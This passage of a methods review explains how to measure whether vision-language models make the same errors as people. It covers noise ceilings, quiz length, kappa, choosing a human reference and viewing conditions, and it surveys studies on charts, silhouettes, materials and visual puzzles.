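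The calculation also treats one person's five answers as independent, but carelessness or good knowledge of the subject will tend to affect all five. An average correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers would multiply the noise by 1.8. With two people and equally hard questions, the noise would exceed all the variance that Ji and Adar observed, so those assumptions cannot all be right.

With the individual answers, a researcher could avoid these assumptions by splitting each image's participants into halves and correlating the halves' scores.

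### How many questions should a quiz have?

Extra questions reduce the noise in each score and cover more of what an image shows. To test how many are enough, Ji and Adar started with ten questions per concept and removed some at random. They compared the model's ranking of the images on the shorter quiz with its ranking on the full one. The Spearman correlation was just under 0.9 with six questions and higher with longer quizzes.

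This test makes short quizzes look more dependable than they are, because the shorter quiz is part of the longer one. A lucky answer on any of the six questions also counts towards the score on all ten. Even if every answer were random, the correlation between the two scores would be √(6/10), or about 0.77.

A Spearman correlation of 0.9 implies, by a rough calculation, that the answers to any two questions have a correlation of about 0.16 across images. This assumes that the questions are interchangeable and that the Spearman correlation behaves like Pearson's. Two separate six-question quizzes about the same images would then have a correlation of only about 0.53. Ji and Adar could check this directly by dividing the ten questions into two quizzes of five and comparing the rankings.

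The choice of questions is a serious source of error for an editor, since another set might favour another image. It matters less when comparing GPT-4o with people, because both took the same quizzes and an unlucky choice of questions affects both their scores.

### How many items?

A correlation of 0.6125 over 160 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.70, using the standard formula for independent items. This interval is for the observed correlation, which is lowered by noise in the human scores. Testing thousands more images with two people each would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be too low because each image's human score would be just as noisy.

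QuizRank's images are not independent, because they come in groups of four that share a subject and a quiz. A confusing quiz can affect all four scores. At the extreme, if each group provided only as much information as one image, the interval would be about 0.37 to 0.78. The true width is probably between that and the width for independent images.

A better method is to resample whole concepts. The researcher draws 40 concepts at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all four images each time a concept comes up. The researcher then calculates the correlation for this new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the correlations forms the interval. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) uses this approach for ratings of how unnatural images look, resampling the base scenes behind the images and splitting the participants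 at random each time.

Even hundreds of items leave considerable uncertainty. Parkinson and colleagues tested a second version of their system on the same 494 photographs and found a correlation of 0.250, with an interval of 0.165 to 0.330. This version scored 44% higher on a standard benchmark but agreed no better with local people.

### How many trials does error consistency need?

Error consistency needs many items because it depends heavily on the few that both observers get wrong. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling items, keeping the two observers' results on each item together. They also simulated pairs of observers with their copying model to see how wide the intervals would be in future experiments. Even with 400 trials, the intervals were about 0.2 kappa wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the data they re-examined.

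They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so this would reduce a width of 0.2 to about 0.13. Observers close to perfect accuracy need more trials. With few trials, some resampled sets contain no errors by one observer, which makes kappa zero and biases the estimate downwards. A QuizRank participant who took five quizzes answered only about 25 questions, far too few to calculate a useful kappa for that person.

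Klein and colleagues then recalculated two well-known sets of results. The first compared 52 image classifiers with people on distorted pictures, usually with four to six people per type of distortion. People were still more consistent with each other than with the models, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On average, the rankings from resampled data had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 with the original, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order.

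The second was Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, with error consistency as one of its measures. The models' individual answers were not available, so Klein and colleagues estimated the intervals from their copying model. One model was clearly first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

Two models can differ in how human-like they are even when the intervals around their kappas overlap. If both models answer the same items, they share some of the uncertainty, which cancels out in the difference between their kappas. Researchers who want to rank models should therefore resample the items, recalculate both kappas each time, and report an interval for the difference.

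### How many times should the model run?

The same standard error formula applies to repeated runs, with n as the number of runs. Many items need few runs because the model always gets them right or always gets them wrong. Suppose a model always succeeds on 45% of items, always fails on 25%, and has a 50% chance of success on each of the other 30%. The reliability of its scores is 0.69 with one run, 0.92 with five and 0.96 with ten. More than ten runs would hardly raise the correlation with people.

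Studies of change on individual items need more model runs per item. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether adding meaningless text to a question changes a language model's accuracy on it. They collected 20 answers per question without the extra text and 20 with it. At an accuracy of 50%, each score has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the two scores would differ by about 13 points on average even if the text had no effect. To allow for this, the researchers simulated the experiment using only answers given without the extra text, and subtracted the average change in the simulation from the change they had measured.

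They also found that reusing the same runs can create false relationships. When they used the same runs to measure both uncertainty and change, questions on which a model was uncertain seemed to change much more than others. When they used separate runs for each, the correlation was a modest 0.21.

*Visual Affect Analysis* averages 50 model runs per image, to roughly match the number of human raters. A fair comparison of averages does not require equal numbers, because people and models can have very different amounts of noise.

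### Splitting a fixed budget

If a researcher can collect 1,600 human answers, the best split between items and people depends on the purpose. Estimating accuracy on particular items takes many people per item, while comparing models by kappa takes many items answered by the same people. For a correlation, the researcher has to balance the number of items against the number of people per item.

The next table assumes a true correlation of 0.8, a model without noise, and single answers with a reliability of 0.16. The last column is a rough estimate of the standard error of the correlation after correcting for attenuation. It includes the uncertainty in the reliability, which researchers must estimate from the same data.

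| People per item | Items | Expected observed correlation | Standard error before correction | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Using 5 to 20 people per item works about equally well here. Two people per item give the most precise observed correlation, but that correlation is far too low, and correcting it adds a lot of uncertainty. If writing items or finding images is expensive, 20 people on 80 items is the better choice. For comparing subgroups of items, 320 items are more useful.

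A researcher can plan a study in the following steps:

1. Decide which quantity matters and how large a difference would change the conclusion.
2. Run a pilot, for example with ten people on each of 50 items, and estimate the reliability of a single answer. With a pilot of this size, an estimate of 0.16 could easily mean anything from 0.08 to 0.25, so it is worth planning for both ends of that range.
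3. List the affordable combinations of people and items. For each one, calculate the reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula, then the expected correlation and its standard error.
4. If items come in groups, such as several images of one concept, simulate the study with whole groups. New concepts usually add more information than extra images of the same ones.
5. Give every item the same number of people, and have the same people answer all the items where possible. A generally careless person then lowers every item's score instead of only a few.
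6. Run the model several times on the pilot items, and add runs until the reliability of its scores is about 0.95.
7. If no affordable combination can detect the difference chosen in the first step, narrow the question before collecting the data. A study too small to rank ten models may still be able to show whether any of them agrees with people as well as a second group of people would.

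## Which people, under which viewing conditions, should the model be compared with?

Collecting more answers per item gives a more precise estimate of human accuracy, but only for the kind of people who took part and the way they saw the images. Someone who sees a photograph for a fraction of a second will miss details that a careful viewer finds. The same model can therefore score above people in one study and below them in another, even on identical items.

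### Four ways of viewing the same image

Kang and colleagues built HumanVQA to measure this effect. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too brief for an eye movement, or for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before the image or after it. In all four combinations, visual noise replaced the image before participants answered.

In total, 153 people gave 35,136 answers. Of these, 100 took part online and 20 in person, and each answered 240 of the 960 items with two options. The other 33 each answered 192 of the items online with the original options. The table shows results for the first 100, and its last column gives the number of models that were more accurate than people on the same items.

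| Condition | Image | Question first appears | Human accuracy | Kappa between one person and the majority of the others | Models scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 0.37 | 13 of 20 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 0.39 | 13 of 20 |
| Free viewing | Self-paced | After the image | 75.8% | 0.51 | 7 of 20 |
| Guided search | Self-paced | Before the image | 81.0% | 0.63 | 6 of 20 |

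Unlimited viewing time added 8.8 points even when people did not know the question in advance. Knowing the question added a further 5.2 points with unlimited time, but only 1.8 points when the image was shown for 80 milliseconds, probably because people had no time to search for the relevant detail.

Seven models therefore outscore people who glimpsed the image but not people who searched it knowing the question. The gap between those two groups of people varies by test, from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe to 24.4 on RealWorldQA. On one item, all five people who searched the image were right, but only one of the six who glimpsed it was. Changing the viewing condition moves each point on a parity plot by a different amount, so no single correction can convert human scores from one condition to another.

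Viewing conditions affect people's accuracy in both answer formats. On the 192 items with their original options, people were 16.7 points more accurate in guided search than after a glimpse. On the same items with two options, the difference was 14.4 points. Eleven models outscored people who glimpsed the image, and six outscored people in guided search.

### Why published human scores are hard to use

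Few reports explain how people viewed the images. Kang and colleagues examined the reports behind 101 tests in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for evaluating VLMs. They found no human score in 52 of the reports, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. They point out that these gaps in documentation don't show that the experiments were careless.

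Viewing conditions matter especially for V\*, which asks about small objects in large photographs. Wu and Xie (2023) reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, or two errors on 191 questions. In HumanVQA, people scored between 48% and 61% on 96 of these questions, depending on the viewing condition. Chance was 50%, and only guided searchers did clearly better.

Image size is the likely reason. The V\* photographs are 2,246 pixels wide on average. For the 35 of 100 online participants whose screens were 1,920 pixels wide, HumanVQA displayed them at 1,200 pixels or less, and participants could not zoom in. Across all ten tests, enlarging the images from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, so many targets may have been too small even at the largest size. A condition with zoom would test this explanation. Until one is run, a model that scores 80% on V\* can only be said to have outscored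 people who saw shrunken photographs and could not enlarge them.

The researchers also looked at the items that models solved but most guided searchers missed. People did 18 points worse on these items in guided search than after a glimpse. Regression to the mean explains at least part of the difference, because the researchers selected items on which guided searchers did badly.

The published scores for two other tests were closer to those of the guided searchers. On Winoground, the published score was 89.5% and guided searchers reached 87.5%. On MMVP, the published score was 95.7% and guided searchers reached 82.5%, even though the published score used a stricter rule that required both answers in a pair to be correct.

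### One person, the average or the majority?

The human reference also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. Suppose a large group answers five two-option items, and the shares answering each one correctly are 40%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 70%. A model that is 70% accurate on every item is 10 points ahead of the average person, who scores 60%, but 10 points behind the majority vote, which is right on four of the five items, or 80%.

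On a parity plot, the average across people places these items between 0.4 and 0.7 on the human axis. Using the majority answer instead moves the hardest item left to 0 and the other four right to 1, which puts those four below the parity line. A single person's answers also produce only 0s and 1s, but which items score 0 and which score 1 depends partly on luck. Over many items, a typical person's accuracy is close to the average.

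In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in real data. They showed people and models 20-second clips of conversations and asked whether the two speakers already knew each other. The average person was right 60.9% of the time, the best model 66.7% and the majority vote 71.9%. Only one of the 92 people scored higher than the majority vote. With only 96 clips, the difference between the model and the majority vote could easily be due to chance.

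Voting helps only if people have some useful information. When participants read transcripts instead of watching the clips, the average person scored 49.9% and the majority vote scored 51.0%, both about chance.

Combining answers by vote helps more when the voters make different mistakes. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 17,680 people on a test of 36 photographs of eyes. The task was to choose which of four words best described the state of mind of the person in each photograph. The average person scored 71% and the average GPT-4o run 90%. With answers combined by vote, human groups reached an estimated 99.8% and groups of GPT-4o runs 95.9%. Repeated runs of one model tend to repeat the same errors, so a vote among them is not the same as a vote among different people.

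A majority that is almost always right is a poor reference for comparing errors. Nearly every point on the parity plot would be at the right-hand edge, and kappa is always 0 when one observer is perfect.

Comparing a model with a majority can also make it seem more human-like. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models' labels for texts with those of three people. Replacing the individual people's labels with their majority label raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, even though the models' labels stayed the same. Anyone who compares a model with a majority should therefore compare individual people with a majority too, as in the HumanVQA table of kappas.

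Each HumanVQA majority is based on only four to nine online answers per item and condition, and Kang and colleagues count ties as correct. If six people guess on a two-option item, each has a 50% chance of being right, but their majority counts as correct 66% of the time. The published disagreement counts for one model imply that the majority was right on about 77% of items after a glimpse and 88% in guided search. Counting ties as wrong would lower these figures to about 70% and 85%.

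Six models outscored the average guided searcher, but only Gemini-3.8-Flash, at 93.5%, is clearly above the guided-search majority.

The average across people is the right reference for a designer who wants to know how many readers will misread a chart. Individuals are a better reference for deciding whether the model could replace one member of a group. The majority answer is useful for checking an answer key, because if most careful people get an item "wrong", the official answer may be incorrect.

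### Which viewers' errors do models share?

Kang and colleagues used the majorities to test whether each kind of model fails on the same items as a different kind of viewer. A dual encoder converts the image into numbers without using the question, so its errors might resemble those of people who glimpsed the image before they knew the question. The other 14 models, autoregressive VLMs, process the image and question together, which is more like guided search.

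The researchers compared each model with each majority by dividing the number of items on which they disagreed by the number expected if errors were random. They called the condition with the lowest ratio (roughly 1 − kappa) the model's best match. If its errors were random, the dual encoder SigLIP would disagree with the glimpse majority on about 430 items and with the guided-search majority on about 410. It disagreed with the glimpse majority on about 370, and the resulting ratio of 0.87 was its lowest.

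Five of the six dual encoders best matched people in the glimpse condition, and the sixth best matched those in the cued glimpse condition. Of the autoregressive models, eight best matched guided search, three best matched free viewing, and the three least accurate best matched one of the glimpse conditions. Even the best matches were not close, since the highest kappa between a model and a majority was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one guided searcher and the others.

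Accuracy probably explains much of this pattern. Every dual encoder was less accurate than every autoregressive model, and unequal accuracies lower the maximum possible kappa. Given the majority accuracies above, SigLIP's kappa could reach about 0.6 with the glimpse majority but only 0.3 with the guided-search majority. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the limits are about 0.4 and 0.7. Because of these limits alone, weak models would tend to agree more with the glimpse majority and strong models with the guided-search majority.

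To reduce this problem, the researchers formed 16 pairs, each with a dual encoder and a strong autoregressive model. In each pair, they removed items that only the autoregressive model had solved until the two models were about equally accurate. None of the dual encoders then best matched guided search, but the autoregressive model did so in only six pairs. Selecting items by the models' own results can also distort the comparison. A separate test that accounts for item difficulty suggests that accuracy explains the match for most dual encoders but not for the strongest autoregressive models.

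The glimpse majority is also a noisier reference, because people agreed with each other less after a glimpse. Without any adjustment, eight autoregressive models best matched guided search. A rough correction for the noise reduced that number to four, and leaving out tied items instead reduced it to five.

When the researchers resampled the items, only five of the 20 models kept the same best match at least 80% of the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a difference between autoregressive models and dual encoders than for a claim about any one model. With the original answer options, 13 of the 14 autoregressive models still best matched a self-paced condition, but the dual encoders scored at chance and no longer had a clear match.

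### Attention, familiarity and skill

Ji and Adar suggest reasons for people's low scores in QuizRank, including inattention and unfamiliarity. They paid participants $1 to $1.25 for five quizzes and describe no attention checks.

Inattention pulls human accuracy towards chance. If half the human answers to a four-option item are random guesses, the item's human accuracy moves halfway towards 25%, so easy items move much further left on a parity plot than hard ones. If half of QuizRank's human answers were guesses and the rest were as accurate as GPT-4o's, people would average about 46% on the correct images and 28% on the distractor images, close to the 44% and 26% that Ji and Adar found.

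This much careless guessing would be surprising, but the averages do not rule it out. Attentive people may also guess when a picture does not show the answer.

Individual answers would help separate these explanations. A careless person should do badly on all five quizzes, while someone unfamiliar with a subject should do badly mainly on the quiz about it. Response times are useful too. In HumanVQA's study with the original options, Kang and colleagues excluded one person whose median response time was 0.1 seconds, when everyone else's was at least 1.8 seconds. Their main online study included eight attention checks, and 84 of the 100 participants passed them all.

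Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance and should not exclude people only because they scored badly on the test items, since that would inflate the human reference.

People who do not already know the answers are a suitable reference for QuizRank, because it is meant to find pictures that help readers learn about a subject.

Skill matters more on some tasks than others. On the test with photographs of eyes, the lowest-scoring 3% of people were right at most 38% of the time, and the highest-scoring 3% were right at least 91% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 90%, which is better than nearly everyone but roughly level with the top group. Akben and colleagues describe that group as "expert-level", but they chose it by test score, not by training or occupation.

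For the conversation clips, differences between people were much smaller than differences between clips. Each person judged only about 32 clips, and Girard and colleagues found that the top scores, around 75%, were close to what luck alone would produce. Choosing the top scorer as the reference would mostly select for luck, unless the researcher tested that person again on new items.

### Choosing and reporting a human reference

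Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard reference. It is the closest of their four conditions to the way researchers usually test VLMs, and it produced the most agreement between people. They also recommend:

- giving people and models the same items, options and scoring
- letting people zoom in or see the full resolution when small details matter, or else labelling the human score as limited by the display
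- reporting the viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance and answer format
- reporting how many people answered each item and how well they agreed

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, also asks for participants' qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and what resources the participants could use. Reports must justify summarising human results with anything other than the mean, unless they summarise the model's results the same way. A report that compares a model's average accuracy with a human majority would have to justify this.

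Guided search is a sensible default, but free viewing may be a better reference for QuizRank, because someone reading a Wikipedia article usually looks at the picture without a quiz question in mind. Guided search is more suitable for a chart that people consult to answer a particular question. HumanVQA's online participants were all US residents who were fluent in English and used a computer, so their scores may not apply to other groups.

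Studies should also report how the model received the images. In HumanVQA, most of the dual encoders received images reduced to 224 by 224 pixels and several autoregressive models could use much more detail, but neither group's input matched what people saw on their screens.

Telling a model to imitate a particular kind of viewer does not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each of the four conditions. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the answers, but each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 points between conditions, while people's accuracy varied by 14 points. On average, the predictions were slightly further from people's actual results than the models' ordinary answers.

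## How closely do current models' errors match people's?

Even the best-matching models that Kang and colleagues tested agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. In studies of other visual tasks, agreement between models and people has ranged from almost none to as much as between two people. It depends heavily on the task and on how accurate the models are compared with people.

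### Chart reading with models from 2024

Verma and colleagues ran eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, on CHART-6, their collection of 851 chart questions. The models were available in spring 2024, and newer ones have since replaced all eight, so the results serve as a baseline.

In the table, the number of people per item is estimated from the number of participants and the number of items each one answered. The last column counts invalid answers, such as text that matches none of the options, as wrong.

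| Test | Items | People per item | Human ceiling | Best model's correlation on valid answers (95% interval) | GPT-4V's correlation on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | 1,135 | 1.00 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.45) | 0.21 |
| VLAT | 53 | 1,135 | 1.00 | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.47) | 0.38 |
| CALVI | 60 | 166 or 497 | 0.99 | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.78) | 0.31 |
| HOLF | 384 | 11 | 0.89 | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) | 0.44 |
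| HOLF-Multi | 216 | 65 | 0.99 | 0.63 (0.50 to 0.74) | 0.55 |
| ChartQA-Human | 125 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.43 (0.29 to 0.56) | 0.34 |

On every test, the upper end of the best model's interval is well below the ceiling, so noise in the human data cannot explain the low correlations. The ceilings are reliabilities rather than their square roots, which would be higher, so the true gaps are slightly larger.

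The correlations on valid answers are hard to compare between models because only 32% to 83% of each model's answers were valid, so each correlation covers a different set of items. When Verma and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, GPT-4V had the highest accuracy and the highest correlation with people of the eight models on all six tests. This suggests that agreement rises with accuracy, although the scores also depend on how well each model followed the answer format.

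GPT-4V seems far more human-like when its scores are averaged by type of task. Verma and colleagues sorted items by whether they required reading values, doing arithmetic or drawing statistical inferences. GPT-4V's average accuracy on these types correlated with people's at 0.94. The reported p-value of 0.005 implies that this correlation covers only six points, presumably the three types split by answer format. Its 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.54 to 0.99.

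Averaging can produce a figure like this even when agreement on single items is weak. Suppose differences between six types of task account for 10% of the variance in both the model's and people's accuracy, and the model and people agree perfectly on the types' relative difficulty. Within each type, the correlation between the model's and people's accuracy across items is only 0.3. The correlation over all single items is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. If each type has 100 items, averaging removes nearly all the item-level variation, and the correlation over the six averages is 0.94. A chart designer could use such a model to learn which types of question are hard, but not which charts people will misread.

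### Silhouettes and the 2026 commercial models

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes, five from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Ten people had named the same silhouettes in an earlier experiment. The models were 15 image encoders, seven vision-language models with downloadable weights, and 23 commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

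People averaged 71.9% accuracy, and 34 of the 45 models scored higher. Only four models reached the average kappa between two people, 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59), GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49). Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa was 0.38.

Both counts depend on small differences. For at least 21 of the 34 models that scored higher than people, the 95% interval for accuracy includes the human average. The best of the ten people scored 84%, and only GPT-5.4 Pro did better, at 85%. The researchers excluded six silhouettes for which that model gave no usable answer. Counting them as wrong would lower its score to 79%.

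Kappa is even less certain. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15 for a kappa of 0.4. Thirteen more models are within 0.06 of the human figure, so a different set of 80 silhouettes could easily change how many reach it. The human figure is uncertain too, since kappa between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

Eighty silhouettes are enough to suggest that the largest differences between models are real. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model, had a kappa of 0.59. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the least human-like commercial models, had a kappa of 0.32, although it was more accurate (82.5% against 77.5%). The difference is clearest on silhouettes where people's most common answer was wrong. Sonnet 5 answered these correctly nine more times than it repeated the common mistake, while Opus 4.6 repeated the mistake three more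 times than it answered correctly, a net difference of 12.

A model that resembles people on silhouettes may not do so on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also asked models to pick the odd one out in 500 sets of three objects. People's typical choice was the same 86% of the time when researchers repeated the test. No model matched that choice more than 56% of the time, and always picking the object in the same position would have matched it 39% of the time. The study ranked the models on each of four tasks, and the rank correlations between tasks were between 0.15 and 0.62.

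*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* compares models with people on distorted photographs, with four people per condition. Vision-language models resembled people more consistently than other image models did, but no model approached the error consistency between people. When the distortions were mild, several models came close to people on misclassification agreement, which compares only the wrong answers. These models made human-like mistakes, but often on different pictures from the ones people got wrong.

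### Matching materials

*AppCon-Bench* (November 2026) seems to contradict the silhouette results, because more accurate models agreed with people more. It has 3,000 items about the appearance of materials, and each item has answers from seven people and from seven runs of each model. All 12 models have downloadable weights.

In the simplest task, the viewer sees a reference object and decides which of two others is made of the same material. The reference differs from the other two in lighting or shape. People were right 80% of the time and the models 50% to 77%. Kappa between the models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.46. Apart from two models tied at chance, ranking the models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by kappa, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped.

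Larger models were generally more accurate and agreed more with people, but accuracy predicted agreement better than size did. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy and the highest kappa on the three tasks that use a reference and ask for one match. LLaVA-1.6, with 34 billion, was close to chance on all three.

If the researchers calculated kappa on the options chosen instead of on right and wrong answers, higher accuracy alone would raise it, which may explain some of this pattern. Two observers who are right 80% and 77% of the time on two-option items choose the same option 66% of the time even if their errors are unrelated. With 50% agreement expected by chance, that gives a kappa of 0.33. For a model that is right 55% of the time, the same calculation gives only 0.06.

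Another task avoids this problem by comparing which items are difficult for models and for people. Viewers had to find every object that matched the reference among six candidates. The rank correlation between the model's and people's difficulty was 0.51 for Qwen3.8 and close to zero for the two LLaVA models, which were also the least accurate, so agreement tended to rise with accuracy in this study. The main results don't include a comparison of people with each other, so it is unclear how close 0.51 or a kappa of 0.46 is to the ceiling.

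### How both findings can hold

The two studies cover different ranges of accuracy. A model that guesses makes random errors, so its kappa with people is close to zero. As a model improves, it usually starts by solving items that most people also solve, which raises its agreement with people. Once it is as accurate as people, further gains must come increasingly from items that many people miss, and each of those gains lowers its agreement with the people who missed the item.

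All the models in *AppCon-Bench* were below human accuracy on the tasks with a reference, while most models in the silhouette study were above it. The silhouette results also fit this explanation. The correlation between accuracy and kappa, calculated from the published scores, is 0.60 among the 11 models that scored below people and 0.06 among the 34 that scored above them. The second correlation would probably be low anyway, because those 34 models' accuracies span only 13 percentage points and the kappas are noisy.

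The last task in *AppCon-Bench* gives similar evidence. Viewers judged whether two objects were made of the same material, with no reference for comparison. People were right 63% of the time, and six models scored higher. Their kappas ranged from 0.16 to 0.24, with no clear relation to accuracy. Qwen3.8 was 5 points more accurate than the older Qwen3-VL-8B, but its kappa was slightly lower (0.17 against 0.21).

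One reason is that Qwen3.8 tended to call different materials the same. When two objects had different material properties and it had judged them to differ in both glossiness and metallic appearance, it still called their materials the same in 40% of cases, compared with 14% for people.

### Items that are hard only for people or only for models

Models and people can do worse on different kinds of item even when their overall accuracy is close. In the two-option task of *AppCon-Bench*, people were less accurate when the lighting changed (77%) than when the shape changed (83%). Qwen3.8, the model that agreed most with people, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 80% when the lighting changed and 74% when the shape changed.

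In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) altered photographs in 27 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. They asked 18 models to choose the type and severity of each distortion from four options. Three people with experience in imaging answered the same questions for 256 of the 13,500 photographs. Their majority answer was right 65.7% of the time, excluding 23 photographs on which all three gave different answers. The best model scored 61.9%.

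The most surprising gap was on damage left by noise removal, which the human majority identified on five of six photographs while the models averaged 26%, close to chance. The 95% interval for five out of six is about 44% to 97%, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller than it looks. Other differences are less certain because most types of distortion had between 4 and 16 photographs with human answers. For example, on scattered black and white dots, models averaged 66% and people were right on three of six.

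People and several models also had a similar dip in accuracy at the second-mildest severity level. People's accuracy fell from 62% at the mildest level to 54%, and the best model's fell from 65% to 56%. The human dip could be due to chance, since there were only about 40 photographs per level.

*DistortBench* can compare averages for types of distortion, but the human sample is too small to measure agreement on individual photographs precisely.

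*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 12 kinds of image that contain a hidden or altered target, such as a phrase blended into a landscape. Seven people each answered 60 sampled items, which gives only 35 human answers for each kind. People scored 66% on average, and the best model scored 30%.

People did best on hidden phrases (89%), where no model scored above 18%. They did worst on mirrored text (37%), where one model, GLM-5V-Turbo, reached 79%. Across the 12 kinds of image, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and the models' average accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.09, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4V on types of chart task. Twelve averages are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they are enough to rule out one as high as 0.94.

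The models had to describe each image, while people answered a specific question about it. When three models answered the same 60 questions as two of the people, the models scored 18% to 30% and the people averaged 67%, so the difference in format does not explain the gap in accuracy. It could still affect which images seemed hardest.

In *StateSight*, the items that are hard for people also seem to be hard for models. The items involve folding a cube from a flat pattern, counting partly hidden cubes, and counting connected regions in a grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, tested with reasoning switched off, were right 58% of the time on the 19 items that at least 80% of people solved, and 18% of the time on the 22 items that fewer than 70% of people solved. Of the 19 easier items, eight were solved by both models, six by only one, and five by neither. Of the 22 harder items, two were solved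 by both, four by only one, and 16 by neither.

Differences between the three tasks could explain nearly all of this. In the full benchmark, the two models averaged 56% on cube folding, the task people found easiest, and 22% on the other two. If the easy items were mostly cube folding, the results would look much the same even without any agreement within each task.

When a model makes many errors, their overlap with people's errors is also weak evidence that it resembles people. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that most of the inconsistencies that fooled people also fooled models. But no model approached human accuracy, so chance could explain much of that overlap. When models missed the same item, they rarely gave the same wrong answer.

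### When people barely agree with each other

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) uses a task on which people agree only moderately with each other. In each of ten original games, a player repeatedly described abstract shapes so that others could pick them out of a set of 12, and over several rounds the group developed its own shorthand. New participants then read the messages and tried to choose the right shape, with about ten people per game in each condition. Four models with downloadable weights did the same task, and each model's score on a trial was the probability it gave to the right shape.

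With messages in their original order, the models' correlations with human accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. The correlation between two halves of the human participants was only 0.42. With messages in reverse order, the models' correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, and the correlation between the human halves was 0.48.

If 0.42 and 0.48 are plain correlations between halves, the noise ceilings for a model are higher, at about 0.77 and 0.81. The best models reached about a third of the first ceiling and half of the second.

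The models agreed more closely with people when the earlier messages were a random mixture from different games, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.61. They were less accurate in that condition, because the earlier messages no longer helped them learn a group's shorthand. In the other conditions, the models saw the correct answers to earlier trials, while people learned only whether their own choices were right, so a model could learn expressions that people had not worked out. This advantage mattered much less with random messages, which may explain the higher agreement. Tan and colleagues could not calculate a human ceiling for this condition, because participants saw the trials in different orders.

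Among the four models, accuracy was also a poor guide to agreement with people. Gemma 3 was the most accurate in most conditions but never had the highest correlation with people.

### What the newest models add

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced, including all the models in CHART-6 and the main commercial models in the silhouette study, *DistortBench*, *GestaltBench* and *StateSight*. Qwen3.8 in *AppCon-Bench* and Gemini-3.8-Flash in HumanVQA are more recent. Su and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, but only on questions that all their annotators had solved, so their results cannot show how closely its errors match people's.

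*CREATE* (Yang, Jangra and Muresan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on puzzles that show three pictures and ask for the idea that connects them. For example, pictures of a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver lead to "cocktail". Five people attempted each of 80 puzzles and solved 22.8% on average. Opus 5.5 solved 32.5%, and no other model solved more than 12.5% with the same basic instructions.

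Opus 5.5 solved 22 of the 56 puzzles that at least one person solved (39%) and 4 of the 24 that nobody solved (17%). If a puzzle counts as solved by people when any of the five who tried it succeeded, kappa is about 0.17, and the maximum possible with these two success rates is 0.34. This is weak evidence of shared difficulty, because with so few puzzles the gap between 39% and 17% could be chance. Five people per puzzle are also too few to distinguish nearly impossible puzzles from those that one person in ten can solve.

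The models' wrong answers differed more clearly from people's. Across all 11 models, 23% of wrong answers simply described what the pictures showed, compared with 9% of people's wrong guesses. People also gave up on 37.5% of the puzzles, while the models always answered.

### Does agreement rise with accuracy?

Models' errors usually match people's while the models are still less accurate than people. The best current evidence comes from matching materials. The 2024 results on charts fit this pattern, but the four models in the reference games don't.

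Once models are more accurate than people, greater accuracy no longer seems to bring closer agreement with them. The evidence comes mainly from the silhouettes, where the margins of error are large, and from judging whether two objects share a material. The pattern may not hold for every task, and nobody yet knows whether it holds for the newest commercial models.

Newer versions of a model are not reliably more human-like either. On the silhouettes, kappa was 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.59 for 4.6, 0.33 for 4.7 and 0.39 for 4.8. Some of that variation is noise, but the drop from 4.6 to 4.7 is probably too large to be noise alone. Anyone who uses a model to predict people's mistakes should retest it on the same task after every update, even if the new version is more accurate.

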